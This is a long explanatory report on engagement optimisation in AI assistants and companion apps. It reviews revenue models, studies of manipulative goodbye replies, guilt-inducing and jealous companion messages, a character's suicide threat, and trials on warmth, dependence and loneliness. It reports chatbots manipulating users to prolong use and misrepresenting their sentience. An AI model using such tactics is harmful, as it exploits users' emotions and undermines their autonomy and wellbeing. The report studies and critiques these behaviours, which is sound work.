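Meta has openly trained for engagement. Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind its AI characters, with human raters ranking replies by how engaging they were. After the public launch in July 2024, they compared each new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test. They measured breadth (roughly how often people used the characters during the week) and depth (how much active users used them). Seven of the eight versions tested raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Replies also became more cheerful and less preachy over the 15 versions.

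Some of that increase may well reflect better characters, as in version C. The team also checked safety, tone and how well the characters followed instructions, but none of these measures would show whether people were glad they had spent the extra time. Seven days is also too short to study a habit.

Some behaviours associated with longer conversations are worrying. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also ran longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are only correlations, and people who are already absorbed may be more likely to invite such messages. But if the messages do prolong conversations, a developer who selects for longer conversations will get more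 of these messages without asking for them.

### How the companies earn money

Training determines what an assistant does, but how a company makes money affects which results it wants. There are four main revenue models, and many companies combine them.

| Revenue model | The company earns more when | What it has reason to build |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | More people join and fewer cancel | A product that people would miss, although heavy use costs the company computing time |
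| Paid extras | Users buy more messages, memory or images | A free version that runs out just when the user wants to continue |
| Advertising | Users see or click more ads | More conversations, especially ones that could lead to a purchase |
| Usage-based charges | Users send more requests or set longer tasks | Heavier use, up to the point where customers object to the bill |

A flat subscription gives a company the weakest reason to lengthen sessions, because someone who chats all night pays the same as someone who asks one question a week. But the company still benefits from attachment, since a user who believes that a companion loves them is unlikely to cancel.

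ChatGPT now uses all four in some form. Its cheaper subscription, Go, costs $8 a month in the United States and offers more messages, image creation and memory than the free version. People on the free and Go tiers can see ads, while those on more expensive plans don't, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer daily messages. After OpenAI fixed a billing error in November 2026, allowances for its newest model ran out 40% faster, so heavy users have to buy extra tokens more often or move to a higher plan, according to InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026).

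Advertising is the newest of the four and has grown quickly. OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called them a "last resort", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click*. By late March about 85% of users were eligible to see ads but fewer than 20% saw one on a given day, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's US ad pilot exceeds $100 million in annualized revenue* (2026). Annualised ad revenue passed $1 billion in August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). InternetUA reports an annualised rate of $3 billion on Cyber Monday, though OpenAI's finance chief warned that this figure extrapolates from one peak shopping day.

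Even $3 billion is only about 6% of OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was roughly $50 billion at the end of November. That revenue had not grown for two months and was about 20% below the company's expectations, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. So advertising can't yet explain much of how ChatGPT behaves, but its influence could grow. OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). That is about twice its current revenue from all sources.

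The incentive also depends on what advertisers pay for. If they pay each time someone sees an ad, every extra conversation can bring in money. In most ChatGPT campaigns, advertisers now pay for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, so a short chat about hiking boots is worth more to OpenAI than three hours of talk about loneliness. When OpenAI announced its first ad tests, it ruled out ads near discussions of mental health. The nurse's late-night conversations would earn OpenAI little directly, but they may keep her in the habit of using ChatGPT, and she may later ask it about products that advertisers sell, such as boots.

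OpenAI keeps ad selection separate from the system that writes the answers, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes. This is a sensible protection against biased recommendations, but it doesn't remove the incentive to keep people talking, because an assistant can give impartial answers and still be hard to stop using.

Anthropic said in a Super Bowl commercial that its assistant, Claude, would stay ad-free, Axios reports. Without ads, the company has less reason to want idle conversation, but it still earns more when customers keep paying for access.

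### "We do not optimize for time spent"

OpenAI included that sentence in its advertising principles in January 2026, and it may well be true as written. The company has also said it aims for "healthy engagement". Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the New York Times investigation, quotes a spokesperson saying that OpenAI pays attention to whether users return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

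Return visits were a goal for ChatGPT. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" over competition and told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to employees' accounts quoted on Slashdot. The memo he linked to set a target of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

A company can pursue that target without trying to lengthen sessions. But habits form through repetition, so how often someone uses the app may matter more than how long each session lasts. If the nurse opens the app for five minutes every evening before taking her coat off, she adds almost nothing to time spent but counts as an active user every day. The spokesperson's argument is also weaker than it sounds. In the worked example, the user has good reason to return to both A and B, so her return is evidence only that she gets something from the product,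 not that the hooks are harmless.

The Decoder's summary of the investigation goes further, saying that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT specifically to boost interaction. OpenAI's own accounts of the GPT-4o update don't establish that. They describe the company relying too much on users' immediate reactions, which is different from setting out to hook people.

There is some evidence in OpenAI's favour. Fortune (2025) reported that in December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" and postponed the advertising plans so that staff could concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He put the product ahead of new income, although a better product was also the way to win back users from competitors.

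To check the pledge properly, outsiders would need to know which measures OpenAI uses to choose between versions of ChatGPT, and how much weight it gives return visits compared with signs that people are using ChatGPT more than they want to.

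## Features that prolong a conversation or bring the user back

A feed keeps people engaged through what it shows them next, while an assistant relies mostly on words, helped by its memory and the notifications it can send. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots, such as game-like rewards and obstacles to deleting an account. The list was compiled from earlier catalogues of dark patterns, so it doesn't show how common any of them are in chatbots. The paper also notes that a chatbot can produce these patterns without anyone planning them, because developers only influence what the model writes. Training a model for engagement, as Nie and colleagues did with Meta's AI characters, makes this more likely.

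*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides some of the most detailed accounts of how these features affect people. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts of their choice. Some used companion apps such as Replika, while others used ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek or Grok. Participants were recruited on social media, partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships, so the interviews can show how a feature affects someone but not how many users encounter it.

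### Appeals at the moment of goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it, which gives the software a signal that they are about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) searched real conversations for phrases such as "gtg" and "talk to you later". They found farewells in 23% of chats with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those on Flourish, a wellbeing app. In the longest conversations, the share was over 50%.

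They then tested how six of the most popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, chatted for four exchanges and then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies from each app, and two of them judged whether each reply was manipulative. The phrase "1,200 real farewells" in the paper's abstract is misleading because only the apps' replies were real.

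On five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37%) used at least one of six manipulative tactics. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, used none of these tactics, and including its replies lowers the overall rate to 31%.

Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without trying to keep them. It belongs to a public benefit corporation, focuses on mental health and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras, so the comparison can't show which of these differences matters. On three of the other apps, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, so some possessive replies may reflect how someone wrote the character rather than a company's decision to keep users from leaving.

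To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion that ran on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. They received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies modelled on the audit, and could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

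| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Time stayed | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Hints at something still to come | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
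| Refuses to let the user go | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignores the goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics tested kept people longer than the neutral goodbye. The most effective was a cliffhanger, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say before the user left. This tactic produced the paper's headline result of up to 14 times more engagement. The averages in the table give a ratio closer to 16, but the starting figure is so low that the exact ratio means little. In practice, people sent three or four very short messages and stayed about 80 seconds longer. Users can only find out what the "one more thing" is by asking, so the cliffhanger also strongly encourages a reply.

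Participants' ratings of how they had felt suggest that curiosity explained the effect of the cliffhanger. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger helped explain the additional messages after all five tactics, but not the additional time, which is consistent with people sending a quick retort and then leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied. In three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. For example, after Jessie "grabbed" one participant by the arm, the participant offered to talk again after eight that evening.

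In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the cliffhanger worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. It also didn't make people more inclined to quit the fictional app, whereas the needy, demanding and coercive replies did. If that holds for real products, the tactic that keeps people longest also drives away the fewest users. But what people say about quitting a fictional app is weak evidence of whether they would quit a real one.

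These experiments did not cover long relationships. Participants had known Jessie for at most 15 minutes, and they said goodbye because the researchers told them to, not because they had their own reason to leave.

### Follow-up questions

A companion's questions can also keep a conversation going before the user tries to leave. One man whom Chen and Hiniker interviewed told his Grok companion that he had been feeling down, talked about it and said he felt better. The conversation could have ended there, but the companion asked whether the feeling was "a soft warmth, or just relief" and added that it had all the time in the world for him. A Replika user said her companion had a new question after everything she told it.

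One interviewee in *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), a study of people who use language models for mental health support, thought the questions at the end of every chat were a trick borrowed from social media. Another had read about manipulative goodbyes in companion apps and had started using such apps less. Recognising a tactic can evidently make it less effective for some people, though Jessie's users often stayed to argue about tactics they plainly disliked.

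An assistant also has to ask some questions to be helpful, such as what size the customer wears when it is ordering hiking boots. A question is doubtful if its answer serves no purpose except to produce another message, but counting question marks doesn't distinguish these questions from useful ones.

### Validation and expressed need

Constant validation makes users feel safest turning to the companion. One woman told hers that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way to protect herself, and she began to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. Another woman complained to her companion about her boyfriend because she knew it would take her side. A friend might also have taken her side, but might have asked what she had said to him first.

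A companion that expresses need, by contrast, gives the user someone to look after. The woman with the boyfriend said her companion repeatedly asked her every morning whether she really loved him. When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it answered that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He began asking about its worries instead of talking about his own.

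Guilt didn't explain why anyone stayed with Jessie, which De Freitas and colleagues had expected because the chat was short and happened only once. The interviewees had known their companions for between one month and two years, and several felt responsible for them. The woman whose companion kept asking for reassurance suspected that the platform was using his unprompted messages partly to get her to chat, but she still thought he might need company more than she did.

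In the worst case, a woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI after he had become controlling about her clothes. He told her he would kill himself if she left. Another user had based the character on a man in a novel who had a mental illness, so the company probably did not script the threat. The threat still frightened her, and she told the researchers she was afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

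### Memory and unprompted messages

A companion that brings up something the user mentioned last week seems attentive. One interviewee said this made her feel that hers had genuinely listened. The Replika user said she grew fonder of hers as it learned more about her, until it was "more than a tool". When she logged in again several years later to review her chats for the study, it told her it had missed her.

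Memory by itself had little effect in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. Some of the interviewees' relationships lasted much longer than four weeks, so both findings can be right. But the interviewees experienced memory together with warmth, pictures and a personality they had often chosen themselves, so they couldn't know how much each contributed.

Companions use the same knowledge in unprompted messages to bring people back. Their notifications can seem to come from someone waiting for an answer, whereas a social media feed's might report that a stranger liked a photo. One woman told her Character.AI companion about her real boyfriend, then started calling him her "boy best friend" because the companion reacted better to that. When she visited her boyfriend's city, the companion sent notifications asking where she was and why she was with someone else, which she disliked. Jealous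 messages may bring some people back and drive others away, but these studies didn't measure which happens more often.

### Paying for affection

An app can also display affection as a score that rises as the user chats or pays, and unlock more intimate behaviour at each level. Joshi and colleagues include game-like rewards and teasers for paid content in their list. These give the user a goal separate from the conversation and a reason not to abandon their progress.

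Evidence about how well these features work is limited. The clearest example in the interviews comes from a woman who used an app called BIMOBIMO. She said that when she quarrelled with her AI boyfriend, he angrily blocked her and she had to win him back. This quickly used up her free messages for the day, and then she had to pay for more. The company may not have intended quarrels to make money, but the daily message limit means that they do. Chen and Hiniker compare such designs with dating apps that sent "someone likes you" notifications to sell subscriptions.

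### The cost of leaving

When a user starts to delete a Character.AI account, a pop-up warns that they will lose their chats, their characters and "the love that we shared". *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a user who called the message "weirdly manipulative". The warning about chats is fair, because they will disappear, but the mention of love presents deleting the account as a break-up.

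People who get past the pop-up have little help ending the relationship. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which analysed posts in five Reddit communities about AI companions, found that no major platform had designed an ending for these relationships. The Replika user had decided to delete the app once her exams were over, but her farewell conversation made her doubt the decision.

An assistant can be hard to leave even if the user feels no attachment to it. Suppose the nurse's assistant has stored her shift pattern, her sister's wedding plans and which bills are due. A competitor might be better, but she would have to explain everything again and might miss a payment during the switch. Much of this difficulty is a by-product of the assistant's usefulness, and people face something similar when they change accountants. It becomes a dark pattern when a company makes it difficult to move the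 history to another service or close the account.

### Three types of self-described addiction

Shen and colleagues looked for people who said they couldn't stop. They searched 14 Reddit communities for posts and comments about addiction to chatbots, up to April 2025, and analysed 334 entries in which people described their own experience. They identified three types:

- **Escapist roleplay (125 entries):** people become absorbed in stories and characters they create with the chatbot. They often mentioned being able to customise everything, and some kept several versions of a story going at once.
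- **Pseudosocial companion (86):** people become attached to a chatbot as a friend or partner. Constant agreement and human-like appeals contributed, and many of these people were lonely.
- **Epistemic rabbit hole (13):** people keep asking questions long after they meant to stop, helped by instant answers.

The remaining entries didn't give enough information or didn't fit. The researchers think the types share what they call the "AI Genie" phenomenon, in which users can get exactly what they want with almost no effort.

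The size of the first group complicates the picture from the interviews. Many people who feel hooked seem to be drawn by an endless supply of stories made to their own taste, even without a companion that begs them to stay. Removing guilt trips would do little for them. The posts also suggest that writing or gaming helps the roleplayers, while time with other people helps those attached to a companion, but only a handful of entries support each of these observations.

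Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described preoccupation with the chatbot, 32% described conflict with work or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. These figures don't measure how common such problems are among users, because the researchers searched for words like "addiction" and "hooked", and people who enjoy a chatbot without trouble have little reason to post in a recovery forum. Nobody examined the people who did post. The third type is based on only 13 entries.

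### Tests that score models

Researchers can also send many models the same prompts and score the replies. An early example, *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), used 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of dark pattern and tested 14 models that are now several generations old. It found "user retention" in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. That label is misleading, because the test looked for attempts to create a false sense of friendship and involved no users whose retention could be measured.

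*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models with 368 prompts based on Reddit users' accounts of AI companionship. In a typical prompt, the user tells the model that only it truly understands them. Another model judged whether each reply strengthened the bond, for instance by flattering the user or claiming feelings, or set a boundary, for instance by recommending friends or a professional. Bond-strengthening behaviour was more common than boundary-setting in all four models, most of all in Google's Gemma-3 and least in Microsoft's Phi-4.

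They also concluded that models set fewer boundaries as users become more vulnerable, which is the opposite of what one would want. The individual results were more mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted being treated as a person more than the other models did on prompts about love and friendship, but it was among the least likely to set boundaries on prompts about grief, loneliness or mental health. OpenAI's o3-mini held its boundaries better on those prompts. Some warmth towards a grieving person is surely right, so a low score for boundaries isn't necessarily a fault.

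Both tests score one reply to one message, but attachment develops over many messages. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the user's latest message the same and changed what came before it. Simulated users followed set paths through four levels of disclosure, from public facts to emotional vulnerability. In one comparison, the user confided something painful and then returned to everyday remarks, while in another the conversation had been superficial throughout.

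The models often answered the same remark differently depending on what the user had disclosed earlier, especially in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view. The total amount of personal disclosure mattered more than its order or its most intimate moment. Most of the differences were smaller but still detectable after four superficial messages. The researchers also compared eight models with people who had given emotional support in recorded conversations. For several behaviours, the models differed from these people more consistently when users drew back than when they opened up.

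That result resembles the problem at goodbye, since drawing back is a less explicit way of ending a conversation. It also means a model can pass a test of single replies and still behave differently with someone who confided in it an hour earlier. But language models played the users and scored the replies, so the study doesn't show whether real people would have stayed longer.

### When the agent acts on its own

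Shen and colleagues looked for tolerance, one of Griffiths' six components of addiction, but didn't find it in the usual form of ever longer hours. Instead, people opened more threads and used chatbots for more tasks and more kinds of support. The researchers suggest that tolerance to chatbots may show up as a wider range of uses rather than more time.

A user could become much more dependent on an agent that acts for her, even while spending less time with it. Suppose that in spring a nurse spends forty minutes a day talking to her assistant. By autumn it swaps her shifts, pays her bills and drafts her messages to her sister, and she spends five minutes a day approving what it has done. She would now find it much harder to manage without the assistant, and she may have forgotten how to do some of these tasks herself.

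This isn't necessarily overuse. She may be delighted to have the time back, and people have always delegated chores they dislike. It would be overuse if, one convenient step at a time, she had handed over things she would rather have kept, such as writing to her sister.

When an agent can message first, its attempts to draw the user back are also harder to recognise. A chatbot needs a pretext to send an unprompted message, but an agent that has just booked a flight has a good reason to tell the user. If the message also asks how she feels about seeing her sister again, it invites her to talk as well as confirming the booking. Products like Muse and dots reached the public only in September 2026, so there has been little time to study how months of such messages affect people. A company that tracked only time spent would record the nurse's year as a loss of engagement.

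## Whether use leads to dependence

A cliffhanger can keep someone in a chat for another minute and a half without making them dependent on it. Emotional dependence would have to build up over weeks or months, and researchers have only recently run experiments long enough to look for it.

### A month with a warm or a cold chatbot

The central experiment is the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues. To study how an AI's warmth affects people over time, they had to raise or lower one model's warmth by set amounts while changing little else about it.

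They did this with a steering vector. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and updates them layer by layer before it picks the next word. A steering vector is an extra list of numbers, v, which the researchers multiply by a dose, λ, and add to the model's own numbers, h, at a single layer. The model then continues with h + λv. A positive λ makes the model warmer and more eager to build a relationship, a negative λ makes it colder and more formal, and zero leaves it unchanged.

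To find v, the team assembled about 16,000 training examples, each pairing a warm reply with a cold one. They adjusted v until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the cold ones more likely. They used v rather than simply instructing the model to be friendly because users can talk a model out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point warmth scale, while the model steered with v shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

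The trial used five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1) on Llama-3.1-70B, an openly available model from Meta. Roughly 400 people talked to each version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The trial also randomized whether they discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the model could remember earlier conversations. Of the 2,028 adults who signed up, 1,820 reached the final session.

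Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered more questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the long or the short version, so comparing these two groups gives weaker evidence than comparing doses.

The table compares the two warm doses with the two cold ones. Ratings ran from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was, first conversation | +11 points |
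| How engaging the AI was, twentieth conversation | +4 points |
| How helpful the AI was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 points |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Seeing the AI as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
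| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

People found the warm versions much more engaging than the cold ones at first, but most of that difference had disappeared by the end of the month. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from people growing to like a more businesslike AI.

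By contrast, sadness at the end of each week, which the researchers call separation distress, rose over the month in all groups, and rose faster with warmer versions of the AI. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, since 93% said they had enjoyed taking part. That can't explain the difference between the warmer and colder versions, because the study ended for everyone.

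Attachment also grows while excitement fades in a good marriage. Kirk and colleagues see a difference here because people felt less understood by the AI over the month, even as they grew sadder to leave it. The feeling of being understood declined faster with warmer versions.

The researchers also looked for evidence of attachment in people's behavior. After the last session, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took up participants' own time, but 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were twice those of people who had talked to the AI only once. The warm and cold groups did not differ reliably, partly because many people said goodbye to even the coldest version. Some participants may have said goodbye out of politeness, so the evidence that warmth affects attachment still comes mostly from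 self-reports.

### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues estimated a trend for each participant, because averages can hide people whose wanting and liking moved in opposite directions. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the person found the AI, and wanting by the person's sadness at the end of the week. Both rose for 45% of participants and fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more but wanted it less. The remaining 23% wanted it more but liked it less, which the researchers call a signal of "dependency formation".

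That 23% covers everyone in the trial, including people who spent the month discussing government policy with the coldest version, so it is not the share of users whom a warm AI made dependent. The effect of warmth is the difference between the groups. The researchers report it as the number of people who must use a warm AI instead of a cold one for one extra person to show the pattern. This number, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk, was coincidentally also 23, so warmth raised the risk by about four percentage points. When they compared warm, personal conversations with cold, political ones, they found one extra case for every 11 people, or about nine percentage points.

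"Dependency" is a strong word for what the trial measured. The classification depends on whether each trend points up or down, so someone whose sadness rose from 20 to 22 while their enjoyment fell from 70 to 69 would count. Participants didn't have to lose sleep, neglect a friend or fail to stop to be classified as dependent. The result is stronger evidence for the claim that warmth can separate wanting from liking than for the claim that a quarter of users are developing a disorder.

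A month of conversations with a warm version of the AI also brought no measurable benefit to health. For emotional health, which combined questions on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the difference was plausibly between −0.05 and 0.05 standard deviations. Even the small improvement people got from six weeks without Facebook would fall just outside that range. People felt slightly better right after talking to a warm version, by about 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

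The topic of conversation mattered a little more. People who spent the month discussing personal matters ended it with slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with the single-session group, those who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters had stayed about the same. If that comparison is sound, discussing personal matters with the AI did no harm, but discussing politics would have been better for them.

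### Why moderate warmth had the largest effect

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked near λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1, the strongest setting. With most addictive substances, by contrast, a stronger dose tends to produce stronger dependence. An AI that gushes or talks about going on holiday seems to put people off. Kirk and colleagues compare the decline to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human.

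This makes the risk harder to spot, because a company that tested for chatbots that declare love would miss the version people became most attached to, which was merely friendly. That version also scored highest on engagement, so a developer who selects for engagement would tend to pick it.

Commercial models seem to have become more relationship-seeking. The researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking on a ten-point scale. Scores rose by nearly a point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as relationship-seeking as their steered Llama at λ = 0.28, just over halfway from its ordinary manner to the peak. These scores are a language model's judgements of single replies, and newer models may score higher or lower.

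Warmth also changed how participants saw the AI. On average, they still saw it as more of a tool than a friend, but those with warm versions were 14.5 points closer to "friend". This gap was present after one week and then stayed about the same. Belief that AI systems really are conscious was 4.9 points higher after a month with a warm version. One session had no detectable effect on that belief, so the increase seems to require repeated use.

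### Why heavy users fare worse

Kirk and colleagues set how long people talked, but in ordinary life people choose for themselves, and those who talk longest cause the most concern. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for 28 days, for at least five minutes but otherwise as long as they liked. The team, from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

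The first version of the paper, in March 2025, reported that speaking to ChatGPT seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on it than typing did, although this advantage disappeared among heavy users. The abstract of a later revision reports no significant effect of any assigned condition. The remaining finding is that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

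The original finding about voice is doubtful because the analysis compared people who had spent equal time with the chatbot, and voice itself made people talk longer. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 minutes with text. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore unusually keen, while six minutes was ordinary for someone using the expressive voice. If keen users tend to end up lonelier for other reasons, this comparison will make voice look beneficial even if it has no effect.

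The finding about heavy users has a similar weakness. By the end of the month they were lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. Long conversations might have caused this, but something else might have caused both the loneliness and the long conversations. Suppose a man's girlfriend leaves him in the second week, and he feels lonely, stays in, and talks to ChatGPT for half an hour a night. His starting score was recorded before the breakup, so adjusting for it doesn't remove the breakup's effect, and the data will show a heavy user who became lonely. People who were already growing attached to ChatGPT may also have talked to it longer for that reason.

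Only an experiment that assigns some people to talk for an hour a day and others for five minutes could separate these explanations, and Fang and colleagues did not run one. Their participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes, much less than the housebound man spends with Replika.

### Relief tonight, loneliness next month

Neither trial had a group that did not use chatbots, so neither could show whether talking to one leaves people better or worse off. Studies that include such a comparison mostly concern loneliness, and their results depend heavily on when the researchers question participants.

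In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Puntoni and colleagues had people talk to an AI companion for about 15 minutes. Their loneliness fell right afterwards, about as much as it did for people who had talked to another person. The same relief appeared when people had a session every day for a week. Erik Hermann, a marketing professor who was not involved, told Schoenberger that this was the first rigorous causal evidence of "momentary relief from loneliness". Puntoni thinks the long-term effects need more research and could be harmful, according to Knowledge at Wharton.

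Chatting with a bot may make people feel better in the moment without making them less lonely over two weeks. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues with 296 students in their first term at university. Every day, some texted a fellow first-year they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot built to be an ideal supportive friend, and some wrote one sentence in a journal. Students who chatted with Sam felt less bad afterwards than those who wrote in the journal, but after two weeks their loneliness had changed no more than the journal writers' had. Loneliness fell only among those who texted another student, by around nine per cent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

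The chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students were more likely to respond with empathy to a person. Li suspects that people also need the chance to look after someone else. That explanation is plausible, but the human partner was also a potential friend on the same campus, which a chatbot could not be. Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher, points out that students have plenty of people around them and that a chatbot companion might do more for an isolated older person.

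A much larger trial in France found harm. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group enjoyed the conversations, but their loneliness and low mood increased and their life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the study had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family.

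A trial of that size can detect very small effects, so the harm it found may be minor for any one person. Its control group also took up no new activity, and thinking about one's personal life every day might make some people feel worse even if they wrote in a notebook instead of talking to an AI. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that conversations with an AI may prolong rumination. In the British trial, people who discussed personal matters had slightly worse emotional health, which fits that suggestion. The drop in time spent with others is harder to explain by rumination alone, and would be expected if the AI had replaced human company.

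Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, found no such effect. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks with either Replika or word games such as Wordle, and 155 finished. The groups did not differ in loneliness, social health or the effect they thought the activity had on their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that a study of 12,365 people would detect.

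People who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their social lives more, mostly for the better. But they scored no better or worse than the rest on a separate questionnaire about social health. They may have been right about benefits that the questionnaire missed, or they may have credited Replika because they were fond of it.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 active ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely relative to the one-day group, met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they started using AI again.

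For 84% of these participants, productivity was the most frequent use. Some said that without AI they had asked other people for help with tasks, which suggests that an assistant could make someone lonelier even if they feel no attachment to it. If the nurse used to ring her sister for help wording an awkward email and now asks ChatGPT, she no longer has that conversation with her sister. But the statistical evidence on loneliness was only moderately strong (p = 0.03), and, as in the social media trials, participants could guess what the researchers expected.

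### Why short and long studies disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. A person can feel less lonely after a kind conversation and still have nobody to invite to dinner. Short experiments measure the immediate relief, while longer ones measure whether people remain isolated over time. In Li's experiment, students' moods improved after each chat, but they were no less lonely after two weeks.

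The experience also changes over time. A new companion is interesting, but in the British trial that advantage shrank quickly. Meanwhile, any harm to other relationships takes a while to appear. Fifteen minutes with an AI displaces almost nothing, but over a month of evenings a user can skip several calls to friends, who then stop expecting them.

How well a chatbot does also depends on what it is compared with. It does better than watching videos alone, about as well as a short talk with a stranger in a laboratory, and worse than two weeks of texting the same fellow student. For the housebound man, the realistic alternative to Replika may be television. For the student at two in the morning, it may be sleep or the people down the corridor.

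Experiments also assign chatbots to people who did not seek one out. Almost all of Guingrich and Graziano's participants might have been indifferent to Replika, whereas its real customers chose to use it. Trials estimate the effect on an average volunteer well, but dependence may be a problem for people who are far from average.

### Following users for a year

Longer studies follow people who chose to use chatbots, so the researchers don't control who uses them. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that in each survey, 26% to 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially, such as for company or advice about life decisions.

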